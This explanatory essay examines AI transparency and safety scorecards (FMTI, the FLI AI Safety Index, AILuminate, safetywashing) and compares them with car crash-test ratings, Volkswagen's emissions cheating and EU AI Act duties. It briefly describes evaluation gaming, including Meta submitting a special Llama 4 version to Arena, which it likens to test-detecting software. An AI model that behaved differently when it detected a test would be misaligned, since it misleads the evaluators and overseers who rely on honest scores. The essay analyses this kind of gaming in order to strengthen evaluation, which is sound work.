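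Some of the other gains involved no change in conduct. The average score for data labour, which covers the treatment of people who prepare training data, rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more of the companies in the second edition said they used no outside workers for this work. Without those companies, the average was 36%. Of the developers that disclosed using outside workers, only Stability AI said what it paid them.

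Bommasani and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the index caused the whole improvement, since companies rarely explain why they change. They point to two earlier cases, one of which is Ranking Digital Rights, a scorecard of technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression. Kogen interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 campaign groups about the scorecard and concluded that it had clearly influenced companies.

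The other case comes closer to an experiment. In 2017 researchers tested face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found that accuracy differed greatly between demographic groups. A year later all three had narrowed the gap considerably, while systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, had gaps as large as those first found in the other three. The comparison suggests that being named made a difference. But a face recognition system that fails on some customers is a faulty product, so the companies also had a commercial reason to fix it.

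### Why the average fell in 2025

The third edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reports a fall of 17 points in the average. Part of this comes from a change in who took the test. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and the image company Midjourney were all new, and all scored below average. For the six companies in every edition, the scores and year-to-year changes that the researchers published give these figures:

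| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of the six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

These six companies' scores fell by 11 points on average, while the average for all companies fell by 17. The six also remained more transparent than in 2023, which the averages for all companies barely show.

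Even this comparison is unreliable, because the researchers rewrote the test. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were revised. Many became harder to meet. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. A company could therefore lose points while disclosing as much as before.

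Harder questions don't fully explain the change in scores, however. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72 on the same new indicators. Some companies also became less transparent, withholding information they had disclosed before. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, although its report on Llama 2 had listed the kinds of dangerous request it considered.

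Companies also became less willing to take part. The researchers contacted 23 companies, and only seven filed reports. Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Adobe, Baidu, Cohere and 01.AI declined, while Stability AI and Zhipu AI did not reply. One company said it was not an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to other businesses, and a third said its staff were too busy. The researchers then wrote reports for six important companies that had not filed their own, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

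Companies that filed their own reports averaged 54 points, against 25 for those that declined. A company can include unpublished facts in its report, while researchers can find only what is already public. Companies that decline to report may also be more secretive. On six indicators that cover things anyone can see, such as whether the company released the model's weights, the gap was much smaller, 4.6 points against 3.5. A low score for a company that declined therefore partly reflects its decision not to file a report.

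### Disclosure that does help sales

The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers care more about how a model was built because they take on some of its risks when they put it in their own products. IBM advertises its Granite models as a trustworthy alternative to models trained on pirated data. IBM got every upstream point and even disclosed that its model cost about $10 million to build. Because transparency is part of what IBM sells, its high score is weak evidence that a scorecard can move a company to act against its commercial interest.

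Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues think that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top. The reasons Anthropic and Google gave for withholding information fit this view. Anthropic told the researchers that the information for 27 indicators was proprietary, and Google said that figures for computing power could help competitors work out its methods. Keeping such information secret is probably worth much more to these companies than a few more points on a scorecard.

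The index still got large companies to disclose some information where doing so carried little risk. An earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their models from theft found that 11 had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement to new disclosures made for the index. A company can describe its security in general terms without helping a thief or a competitor much.

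### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from new technology. Its AI Safety Index grades companies on their conduct as well as their openness. The fourth edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Example of what it covers | Best grade | Companies that failed |
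|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Testing models for dangerous abilities | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, serious incidents, military use | B- | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | Written rules for when a model is too dangerous | B- | 2 |
| Existential safety | Plans for controlling much more capable AI | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | Protection for whistleblowers | B | 4 |
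| Information sharing | Publishing the instructions given to a chatbot | B+ | 0 |

The institute's staff collect public documents, news reports and benchmark results, and send each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and give letter grades in the domains they know about. They include Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Yi Zeng, head of an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, founder of the campaign group Encode. The institute converts each grade to a number, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F. It averages the numbers within each domain, and then averages the six domains.

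IEEE Spectrum reported the results of the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, according to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gives the grades for the third edition.

| Company | First edition, 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
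| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | F | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | D+ or lower | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | Yes |
| Alibaba | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | No |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | No |
| DeepSeek | – | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | No |
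| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) | No |

Small changes in letter grades mean very little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 cutoff. It would have kept its C+ if about three graders had each graded it one step higher in a single domain. Meta's rise and xAI's fall are larger and harder to attribute to chance, although one new grader and two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, also affected the results.

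### Did the grades change what companies did?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He said more than half of them now answer it, up from almost none at first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) includes no example from him of a decision that changed, and as the index's organiser he has an interest in its success. The survey has still made some information public for the first time, because the institute publishes the answers in full. But xAI, which had always answered, stopped in 2026.

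Whistleblowing policies are the most promising case for finding that a scorecard influenced developers. In the summer of 2025 only OpenAI had published its full policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). OpenAI acted after journalists revealed contract terms that stopped former employees from criticising it, so its decision can't be credited to the index. The institute asked the other companies to publish their policies, and the campaign *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* used the index to support the same demand.

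By June 2026 Anthropic had published its policy too, and Meta and Google DeepMind had released some details, partly through the survey. The timing fits the idea that the index helped, but Future of Life Institute (2025) also records two other pressures on Anthropic. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which Anthropic had signed, recommends publishing such policies, and in September 2025 the company endorsed a California bill that protects whistleblowers. No evidence has emerged from inside Anthropic to show which of these mattered, so we can't say that the index caused the change.

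The index did not stop Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from weakening or dropping their various promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. All four had done so by the summer of 2026, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. A company that paused could lose its position in the market, and a better grade would not make up for that.

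Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, even though one grader wrote that the company's decision to weaken its promise had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The graders praised the new version for its detailed definitions and its provision for outside reviews, which probably outweighed the weaker promise when the institute averaged the grades. A reader who saw only the letter grade would think that the framework had simply improved.

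### Objections to the scorecards

The graders' own opinions influence the AI Safety Index. Axios notes that panel members Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj have serious concerns about advanced AI, and that the institute has long campaigned on the subject. A panel that thought the dangers exaggerated would surely not have failed six of the nine companies on existential safety. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, though a company could run its laboratory very carefully and still disagree with that policy.

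The institute replies that it chose graders for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that the graders apply fixed standards. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the graders disagree. Publishing the range of grades for each company, without naming the graders, would answer part of the objection. The Transparency Index depends much less on opinion. Two researchers score every answer separately, and in 2025 they agreed on 89% of 1,300 decisions before discussing the rest.

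Mistral has a different complaint. It told Axios that the index penalises its approach of releasing models that customers can download, adapt and fit with their own safety controls. This is reasonable for one indicator, on whether a company stops customers from training away a model's safeguards, because a company has little control over a model once people have downloaded it. But it doesn't explain why Mistral failed five of the six domains, since a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework or answer a survey.

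Both scorecards also rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't check most claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It can't always tell a company with bad safety practices from one that has good practices but doesn't write about them. This especially affects Chinese companies, which are more likely to follow government standards than to publish voluntary promises. The institute now gives its graders a summary of the relevant Chinese rules, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai still lost marks for having no published framework.

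Grading companies on their documents gives them a reason to write policies even if they don't follow them. The AI Safety Index partly guards against this by assessing a company's record as well as its policy. Its graders found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, for instance, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. Graders can also ignore an indicator they consider superficial because the institute sets no fixed weights, although this makes the grades less consistent.

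The Transparency Index has responded to the same objection by requiring more specific disclosures. To earn the point for letting outsiders repeat its tests, a company now has to publish the code and prompts it used. But the index also gives some points to companies that say they lack a piece of information and name the supplier that has it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much electricity the training used. This is fair to small companies that rent their computers, but the public still doesn't get the information.

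### AILuminate: grading the model's behaviour

Evaluators can test how a model behaves instead of relying on company documents. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, does this with prompts that invite harmful answers. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and breaches of privacy, and gives each system one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, *AILuminate*, 2025). A better company policy improves the grade only if it changes the model's answers.

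AILuminate grew out of an earlier MLCommons test, version 0.5, released in 2024. Its makers found problems in it that could have given people a false sense of safety. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), more than 100 researchers and engineers, including employees of Meta, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, then worked on fixing these problems for AILuminate. This gave MLCommons expertise that an outside group would struggle to match, but it also means that companies with models to grade helped write the test.

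AILuminate has not become the standard measure of safety the way SWE-bench Verified became the standard for coding. The AI Safety Index doesn't use it, relying instead on safety benchmarks from Stanford, the Center for AI Safety and the makers of the TrustLLM test. A developer that wants to be seen as safe can therefore choose among several tests and advertise whichever suits it best.

### "Safetywashing"

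*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) argues that a good result on a safety benchmark may not show that a company did any safety work. The paper compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability, meaning their knowledge and reasoning. On many of the benchmarks, the scores followed capability closely and also followed the amount of computing power used in training. A company could therefore train a bigger model, get a higher safety score and announce progress on safety without having worked on it.

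Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for general capability. On safety test A they rank 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, and on safety test B they rank 3, 5, 1, 4, 2. The rank correlation with capability is 0.9 for test A and −0.3 for test B, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. A buyer would learn almost nothing from test A beyond what an ordinary capability ranking shows. Test B measures something else, but showing that it measures safety would take further work.

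Ren and colleagues propose that safety researchers concentrate on goals that can be separated from general progress in capability, and judge benchmarks partly by whether they make this separation. This would make false claims of safety progress harder to make, but a strict version of the rule would give researchers no credit for work that improves safety and capability together, such as training a model to admit when it doesn't know something.

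A safety score that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. A model that gives correct medical advice because it knows more medicine is safer for the person asking. Capability and safety might also rise together because both cost money, and the companies with the most capable models are among the richest and can afford the most safety research.

Comparing models of similar capability would help separate these explanations. Suppose, across many models, a gain of 10 points in capability usually comes with a gain of 8 points on a safety test. If a new model gains 10 points in capability and 12 in safety, the 4 points above the expected 8 are better evidence of separate safety work than the full 12. Developers' announcements would be more informative if they included this adjustment, but developers have little reason to volunteer it because it makes the improvement look smaller.

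In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI did best on the safety benchmarks, while DeepSeek and Mistral did much worse. We would expect roughly that order if the benchmarks mostly measured capability, and also if the first two companies had worked harder on safety, so it is hard to tell from the scores which explanation is right. The graders didn't put much trust in the benchmarks, and one described passing them as "basic functionality".

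They gave more weight to serious incidents, including lawsuits that blame OpenAI's chatbot for a teenager's suicide and reports that xAI's Grok had produced sexual images of minors. A more capable model does not automatically improve a company's record of incidents. But a product with hundreds of millions of users will have more incidents than an equally safe one with few, so a fair comparison would have to account for how many people use each product. The Transparency Index finds that usage is one of the subjects companies are most secretive about, and in 2025 no company gave detailed figures for how much people used its main model.

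## Crash-test ratings and vehicle safety law

AI scorecards are too new to show whether companies with better grades do less harm. By contrast, governments have set minimum safety standards for cars for decades while independent groups have crash-tested the same models and published grades, so researchers can check those grades against road deaths.

### The legal minimum and the graded test

In the United States, carmakers must certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, the first of which took effect in 1968. A car either meets a crash standard or doesn't, so buyers can't use certification to tell which of two legal cars is safer.

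In early 1997, European law required only one crash test, a 30 mph frontal crash without dummies, according to *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017) by the AA, a British motoring organisation. A car passed or failed depending on how far its steering wheel moved, and nobody published the results. Carmakers had lobbied hard to weaken the stricter tests the European Union was planning. The EU eventually agreed on new tests after lobbying by the FIA, an international motoring federation, and an intervention by the European Parliament. But these would apply only to new models from 1998, and not to every new car until October 2003.

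Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, published its first ratings in February 1997. Its backers included motoring organisations and the British and Swedish governments. It based its tests on the upcoming legal ones but ran the frontal crash at a higher speed. Cars could earn up to four stars, and a car that just met the future law would get about one.

The American counterpart is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit that car insurers fund entirely. It began rating crash protection in 1995 and grades vehicles good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Neither body can keep a car off the market, so their influence depends on buyers and carmakers caring about the ratings.

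Governments can also publish ratings, as the US road safety agency, NHTSA, does with its five-star programme. In 2025, NHTSA delayed tougher requirements for its star ratings after carmakers asked for more time, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

### The Rover 100

Euro NCAP first tested seven small cars. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* reports that the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars, four others got two and the Rover 100 got one. In the frontal crash, the Rover's door split apart, the pillar beside the windscreen moved back 488 mm and the steering wheel 312 mm. Euro NCAP (1997) added that a little improvement would have earned the car a second star.

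Rover could legally have kept selling the car unchanged until 2003. The AA says the company withdrew it within six months as a direct result of the test. *Rover 100 ends* (1997), from the British motoring site Honest John, dates the last car to December 23, more than ten months after the rating. Rover may have kept building the car after deciding to drop it, but the timing is unclear from these sources.

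Sales collapsed after the test, according to Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*, but the car was also getting old. Rover had launched it in 1990 as the Metro and never replaced it, expecting buyers to choose the Rover 200 instead, according to Honest John's history of the model. The cars that received two stars all stayed on sale. The rating probably led Rover to drop an ageing model sooner, and Rover might have redesigned a newer car instead.

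Carmakers complained that Euro NCAP's tests were so severe that no car could get four stars. Volvo's S40 got four stars five months later. That is too little time to design a car, so Volvo must already have known how to build a much safer one than the law required. Euro NCAP's first effect was to show buyers differences in safety that already existed between cars.

Euro NCAP has since added a fifth star and usually tightens its requirements every two years, according to *European NCAP Program Developments to Address Driver Distraction, Drowsiness and Sudden Sickness*. More than 90% of cars sold in Europe have a rating.

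### The small-overlap test

The original IIHS frontal test crashes 40% of a car's width into a barrier. By 2012 the test was saturated, with virtually every new vehicle earning a good rating. Drivers of those vehicles still died in frontal crashes, and about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured them involved only the car's front corner.

IIHS therefore introduced a small-overlap test, which imitates hitting a tree or a pole. In the test, 25% of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. Most of the main front structure misses the barrier, so the passenger compartment has to withstand much more of the force.

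Only three of the first 11 cars earned a good or acceptable rating, Claims Journal (2012) reported, although all were luxury or near-luxury models. The Mercedes-Benz C-Class and Audi A4 were among four that got a poor rating. Toyota's Camry and Prius V did equally badly that December, and Adrian Lund of IIHS said Toyota had "dropped the ball a bit", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are cheap cars safer than expensive ones?*

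Carmakers responded quickly to the small overlap crash test. Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*, found that 13 carmakers had already redesigned models to do better. Some reinforced the passenger compartment or added fender parts that absorb energy. Others added structures that catch the barrier and push the car sideways.

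When the small overlap front crash test began, about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. Two-thirds of 2017 models earned a good rating, and by March 2023 nearly every vehicle tested did, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

### The side that nobody tested

In 2016 IIHS crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) gives the ratings they would have earned for passenger-side protection.

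| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The barrier pushed as much as 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and 10 inches further into the Rogue. Once engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see structural differences between the two sides of each vehicle. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical but also held up much worse on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker metal only on the driver's side. The other three vehicles had similar structures on both sides.

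Four of the seven makers seem to have strengthened mainly the side that IIHS tested. They hadn't cheated, since every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger, and IIHS had encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. But a buyer who saw a good rating would reasonably have expected it to apply to both front seats, and more than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

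For comparison, IIHS ran the older 40% test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. Countries where people drive on the left run that test on the opposite side of the car, so a carmaker selling worldwide has to strengthen both sides. No other organisation ran the small-overlap test, so carmakers had no such reason to prepare for it on the passenger's side.

IIHS added a passenger-side rating in 2017 and required 2018 models to earn a good or acceptable result to qualify for its top award. In the first round, 10 of 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). Comparing these cars with the SUVs doesn't directly measure improvement because they are different kinds of vehicle. But several of the cars had new passenger airbags that seemed designed for the test, and by 2023 virtually every vehicle tested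 earned a good rating on both sides.

IIHS also lets automakers submit video and data from their own passenger-side tests, which its staff evaluate. It repeats some of the tests as a check.

### Do better ratings mean fewer deaths?

Several IIHS studies compare drivers' risk of death in vehicles with good and poor ratings. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) reviews the earlier ones, including Farmer's 2005 study of the 40% test. The side-crash result comes from *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (IIHS, 2011), and the small-overlap result comes from *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023).

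| Test | Crashes studied | Reduction with a good rating instead of a poor one |
|---|---|---|
| 40% overlap | Head-on | 74% (odds of death) |
| 40% overlap | All crashes between two vehicles | 34% (odds of death), could be chance |
| Side | Left side | 70% |
| Small overlap | All frontal | 12% |

The 12% figure probably understates the small-overlap rating's effect in the crashes it was meant for. Federal records don't identify small-overlap crashes, so Teoh and Monfort had to include every frontal crash. If a quarter of the deaths came from small-overlap crashes and the rating made no difference to the others, a 12% reduction in all deaths would mean a 48% reduction in deaths from small-overlap crashes.

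Careful people may also choose safer cars. The studies adjust for drivers' age and sex and for vehicles' type and weight, but not for every difference in how people drive. Schumacher and colleagues found that people in lower-rated vehicles wore seat belts less often, which would make a good rating look more protective than it is.

They estimate that better performance in five IIHS tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. For each test and year they calculate

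lives saved = D × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

D is the number of deaths in the relevant kind of crash, and E is how much lower the death rate is in vehicles with a good rating. G is the share of rated vehicles on the road with a good rating, and G₀ is that share when the test began. Suppose 1,000 people die in side crashes in a year, a good rating cuts the death rate by 47%, and the share of rated vehicles with a good rating has risen from 10% to 60%. The formula gives about 327 lives saved.

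The formula treats the entire rise from 10% to 60% as an effect of the test, but some of it might have happened anyway. While IIHS was running its tests, new federal rules led makers to fit side airbags and electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids. Schumacher and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the rules by counting only vehicles with both features from model year 2008 onward. This lowered the estimate only from 54,887 lives to 52,937. Calculating separately for people with and without seat belts lowered it to 48,352, partly because that calculation leaves out deaths where belt use was unknown.

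This is a sensible correction, but it can't show how much stronger carmakers would have made their vehicles without ratings, because there is no comparable group of untested cars. Timing gives the researchers' case some support. For example, about 90% of rated vehicles already had a good IIHS side rating when the government's rating programme added a side-pole test for 2012 models.

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits federal standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. We can't add the IIHS figure to this total because both programmes encouraged some of the same improvements, and some survivors probably appear in both figures.

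IIHS also reports that its tests returned nearly 900 times their cost, but it counts only the $600 million insurers gave the institute, not what carmakers and buyers paid for stronger vehicles. NHTSA's comparison includes the cost of meeting its standards, and the benefits are about 17 times the costs.

IIHS has an interest in finding that its ratings work, so outside evidence is valuable. *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers* found no link between IIHS side ratings and the deaths of adults in back seats. But only 172 of the passengers studied were in vehicles with a rating, and the study covered only crashes in which somebody died, so a crash might be missing from the data if a well-designed car saved everyone in it.

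### Volkswagen and the official emissions test

Carmakers can also game a test required by law. American law limits how much nitrogen oxide, a harmful pollutant, a car may emit. In the official test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a published sequence of speeds.

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began work on a diesel engine for the American market and found that they could not meet the new emissions limit and still attract enough buyers. They wrote software that recognised the published test sequence, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The car turned its emissions controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The same car behaved differently in tests and on the road, whereas Meta had to give Arena a separate version of Llama 4 Maverick to get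 a score its public model couldn't match.

Volkswagen sold these cars in the United States from 2008. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes driving three diesel cars around California with portable measuring equipment. One emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both were below the limit on the official laboratory test. The third car was generally within the limit on the road, except on hills. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015), published by the researchers' university, identifies the two high emitters as Volkswagens.

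The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, funded the work with about $69,387, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The road tests showed a gap but not its cause, and regulators spent more than a year asking Volkswagen to explain it. Its employees blamed technical problems until September 2015, when the company admitted what the software did.

| | Weaker passenger sides | Volkswagen's software |
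|---|---|---|
| How people discovered it | IIHS crashed cars on the other side | Researchers measured emissions on real roads, then regulators investigated |
| Time from first use to discovery | About 4 years | About 6 years to the road tests, 7 to the admission |
| Concealment | None known | False explanations to regulators |
| Consequences | Low provisional ratings, then a new requirement for the top award | About $20 billion in penalties and settlements, a guilty plea and six people indicted |

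The punishments differed so much because Volkswagen had broken the law and lied about it, while the SUV makers had done nothing illegal. IIHS could only publish the results and change its test. The Environmental Protection Agency also changed its testing. A week after formally accusing Volkswagen, it said it would start screening cars for software like Volkswagen's, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

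A fixed test can also mislead even when no one has proved that illegal software was used. Zemo Partnership's *On-road NOx emissions exceed Euro 6 limits by 7 times* (2017) reports that new European diesels emitted, on average, about seven times the legal limit on the road. Some models did far better than others, so cleaner cars were technically possible.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI evaluators is to keep a published test but sometimes run a slightly different one. IIHS found the weak passenger sides by moving a barrier, and the university researchers exposed Volkswagen by testing its cars on the road instead of in the laboratory. A benchmark organiser could write new tasks as difficult as the published ones, as researchers did when they collected new test photographs for ImageNet. A good score on both sets would still not prove that a model was safe, just as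 a car's strong passenger side does not show that its brakes are good.

A top rating can also hide safety differences between cars. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* found that detailed crash measurements still predicted drivers' risk of death, even though at least three-quarters of the vehicles were within the range for a good rating on most measures. IIHS could therefore make its test harder and still measure something relevant to drivers' survival. The makers of a saturated AI benchmark rarely have comparable evidence about whether the remaining differences between models matter to users.

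Car safety ratings can be checked against real crashes because the harm is physical and fairly stable. A crash into a tree at 40 mph injures people in much the same way each year, and the US government records every fatal crash on public roads. AI systems can cause many kinds of harm, from bad medical advice to faulty code, and new uses bring new kinds. No equivalent public count of deaths or losses exists for checking an AI system's safety grade.

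Car insurers also have a direct reason to pay for strict tests, because they save money when crashes injure fewer people. They don't sell the cars, so a poor rating for the Camry costs them nothing. By contrast, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and developers buy evaluations from Arena. Insurers that covered large losses from AI failures would have a similar reason to fund strict tests.

Car designs last long enough for researchers to study them. The Forester's marginal passenger-side rating applied to models from 2014 through 2018, and Teoh and Monfort could use nine years of crash records. AI developers often replace a model within months, so a study that took as long would mostly describe systems that people no longer use.

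## How leaderboards differ from compliance rules for AI

Carmakers must meet legal standards before selling a car, and buyers can then compare cars using published ratings. AI developers have had public rankings for years, but legally enforceable rules are much newer. The European Union has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. In the United States, six companies have made voluntary promises to the White House.

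A typical leaderboard and a typical compliance rule differ in seven ways:

| | Leaderboard | Compliance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target | The organiser, and in practice the best rival | A legislature or regulator |
| What counts as success | Finishing above competitors | Meeting a fixed requirement |
| How quickly it changes | Scores change daily, tests every year or so | Usually over several years |
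| Who must take part | Nobody | Every developer the law covers |
| What failure costs | Sales and reputation | Fines, or losing the right to sell |
| Who checks | The organiser, or the developer itself | The developer first, then a regulator |
| Whether any level is forbidden | No | Often |

### What a developer gains from one more point

Suppose an independent body gives two competing models safety scores out of 100. Both start at 50, and each extra point costs the developer €1 million in safety work.

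Under a compliance rule, a developer whose model scores below 70 pays a fine of €30 million. Reaching 70 costs €20 million, less than the fine, so both developers do it. Going from 70 to 71 would cost another €1 million and save nothing, so they stop there.

With a public ranking instead of a fine, the developer in first place gains €10 million in extra sales, and tied developers get €5 million each. If they are tied at 70, one can spend €1 million to reach 71 and double its reward. The other then gets nothing, but it can spend €2 million to reach 72 and take the €10 million. The race can continue well past 70, but the developers stop when the next point would cost more than €5 million, the most an extra point can bring either of them. They could also spend more in total than first place is worth, so a developer that foresees the race might decide not to enter it.

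The ranking gives developers a reason to improve only when their scores are close. If one model scores 90 and the other 50, the weaker developer would have to spend €41 million to overtake the leader and win €10 million. It gives up, and the leader then has no reason to improve either.

The ranking also doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety. Suppose both models score 30 and each extra point costs €6 million. A point is still worth at most €5 million, so neither developer improves its model, and the organiser lists two unsafe models as joint first. If one of them scored 31, its developer could truthfully advertise it as the safest model on the market.

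A fine alone doesn't guarantee a minimum score in that case either. Raising a score from 30 to 70 would cost €240 million, so both developers would rather pay the €30 million fine and change nothing. They also wouldn't improve only part of the way, because the fine is the same at 69 as at 30. To keep models that score below 70 off the market, the regulator needs the power to stop their sale.

### Developers choose their own tests

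A ranking of two developers depends on both taking the same test. Suppose model A scores 80 on safety test X and 60 on test Y, while model B scores 65 and 75. One developer can advertise first place on X and the other first place on Y, and neither has to improve its model.

Developers choose which benchmarks to report when they announce a model. Of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in 2025 announcements, 63.2% were used by only one developer. Developers also decide how to describe what a test measures. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have all presented it as a test of reasoning.

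Companies increasingly write the tests as well. In the study, 43.9% of the people who wrote the benchmarks worked in industry and 39.0% at universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, industry's share was 49.3%, and 64.5% among those that Western developers used. These figures count authors, so a benchmark with hundreds of contributors affects them far more than one with five. An author in industry may also work for a company that has no model to test.

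The conflict of interest is clearer for the 36 benchmarks that developers helped create and then used on their own models. OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had created, and more than half of the 36 dated from 2025.

Baack and colleagues found no benchmark in the announcements that addressed safety or bias. Developers may still have done plenty of safety testing, since they usually report such tests in model cards, which the study left out. But they weren't using safety scores to compete for public attention when they launched their models, so there was little sign of a race like the one in the example.

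An organiser that runs one test on every model takes away some of this freedom, although a developer can still choose which leaderboards to mention. A government could go further by requiring every developer to use a particular test. The European Union has made evaluation compulsory for the most capable models but hasn't specified which test to use.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's evaluation duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives two ways for a model to enter this category. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models that it considers equally capable.

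The AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It does not require a particular benchmark or set a pass mark. Developers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* adds that these developers must notify the Commission about the model, reduce its risks and report incidents. Developers of less capable general-purpose models mainly have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

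A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they are obeying the Act, while others must show this another way. The code also asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The Commission has also issued guidelines on general-purpose models. These aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

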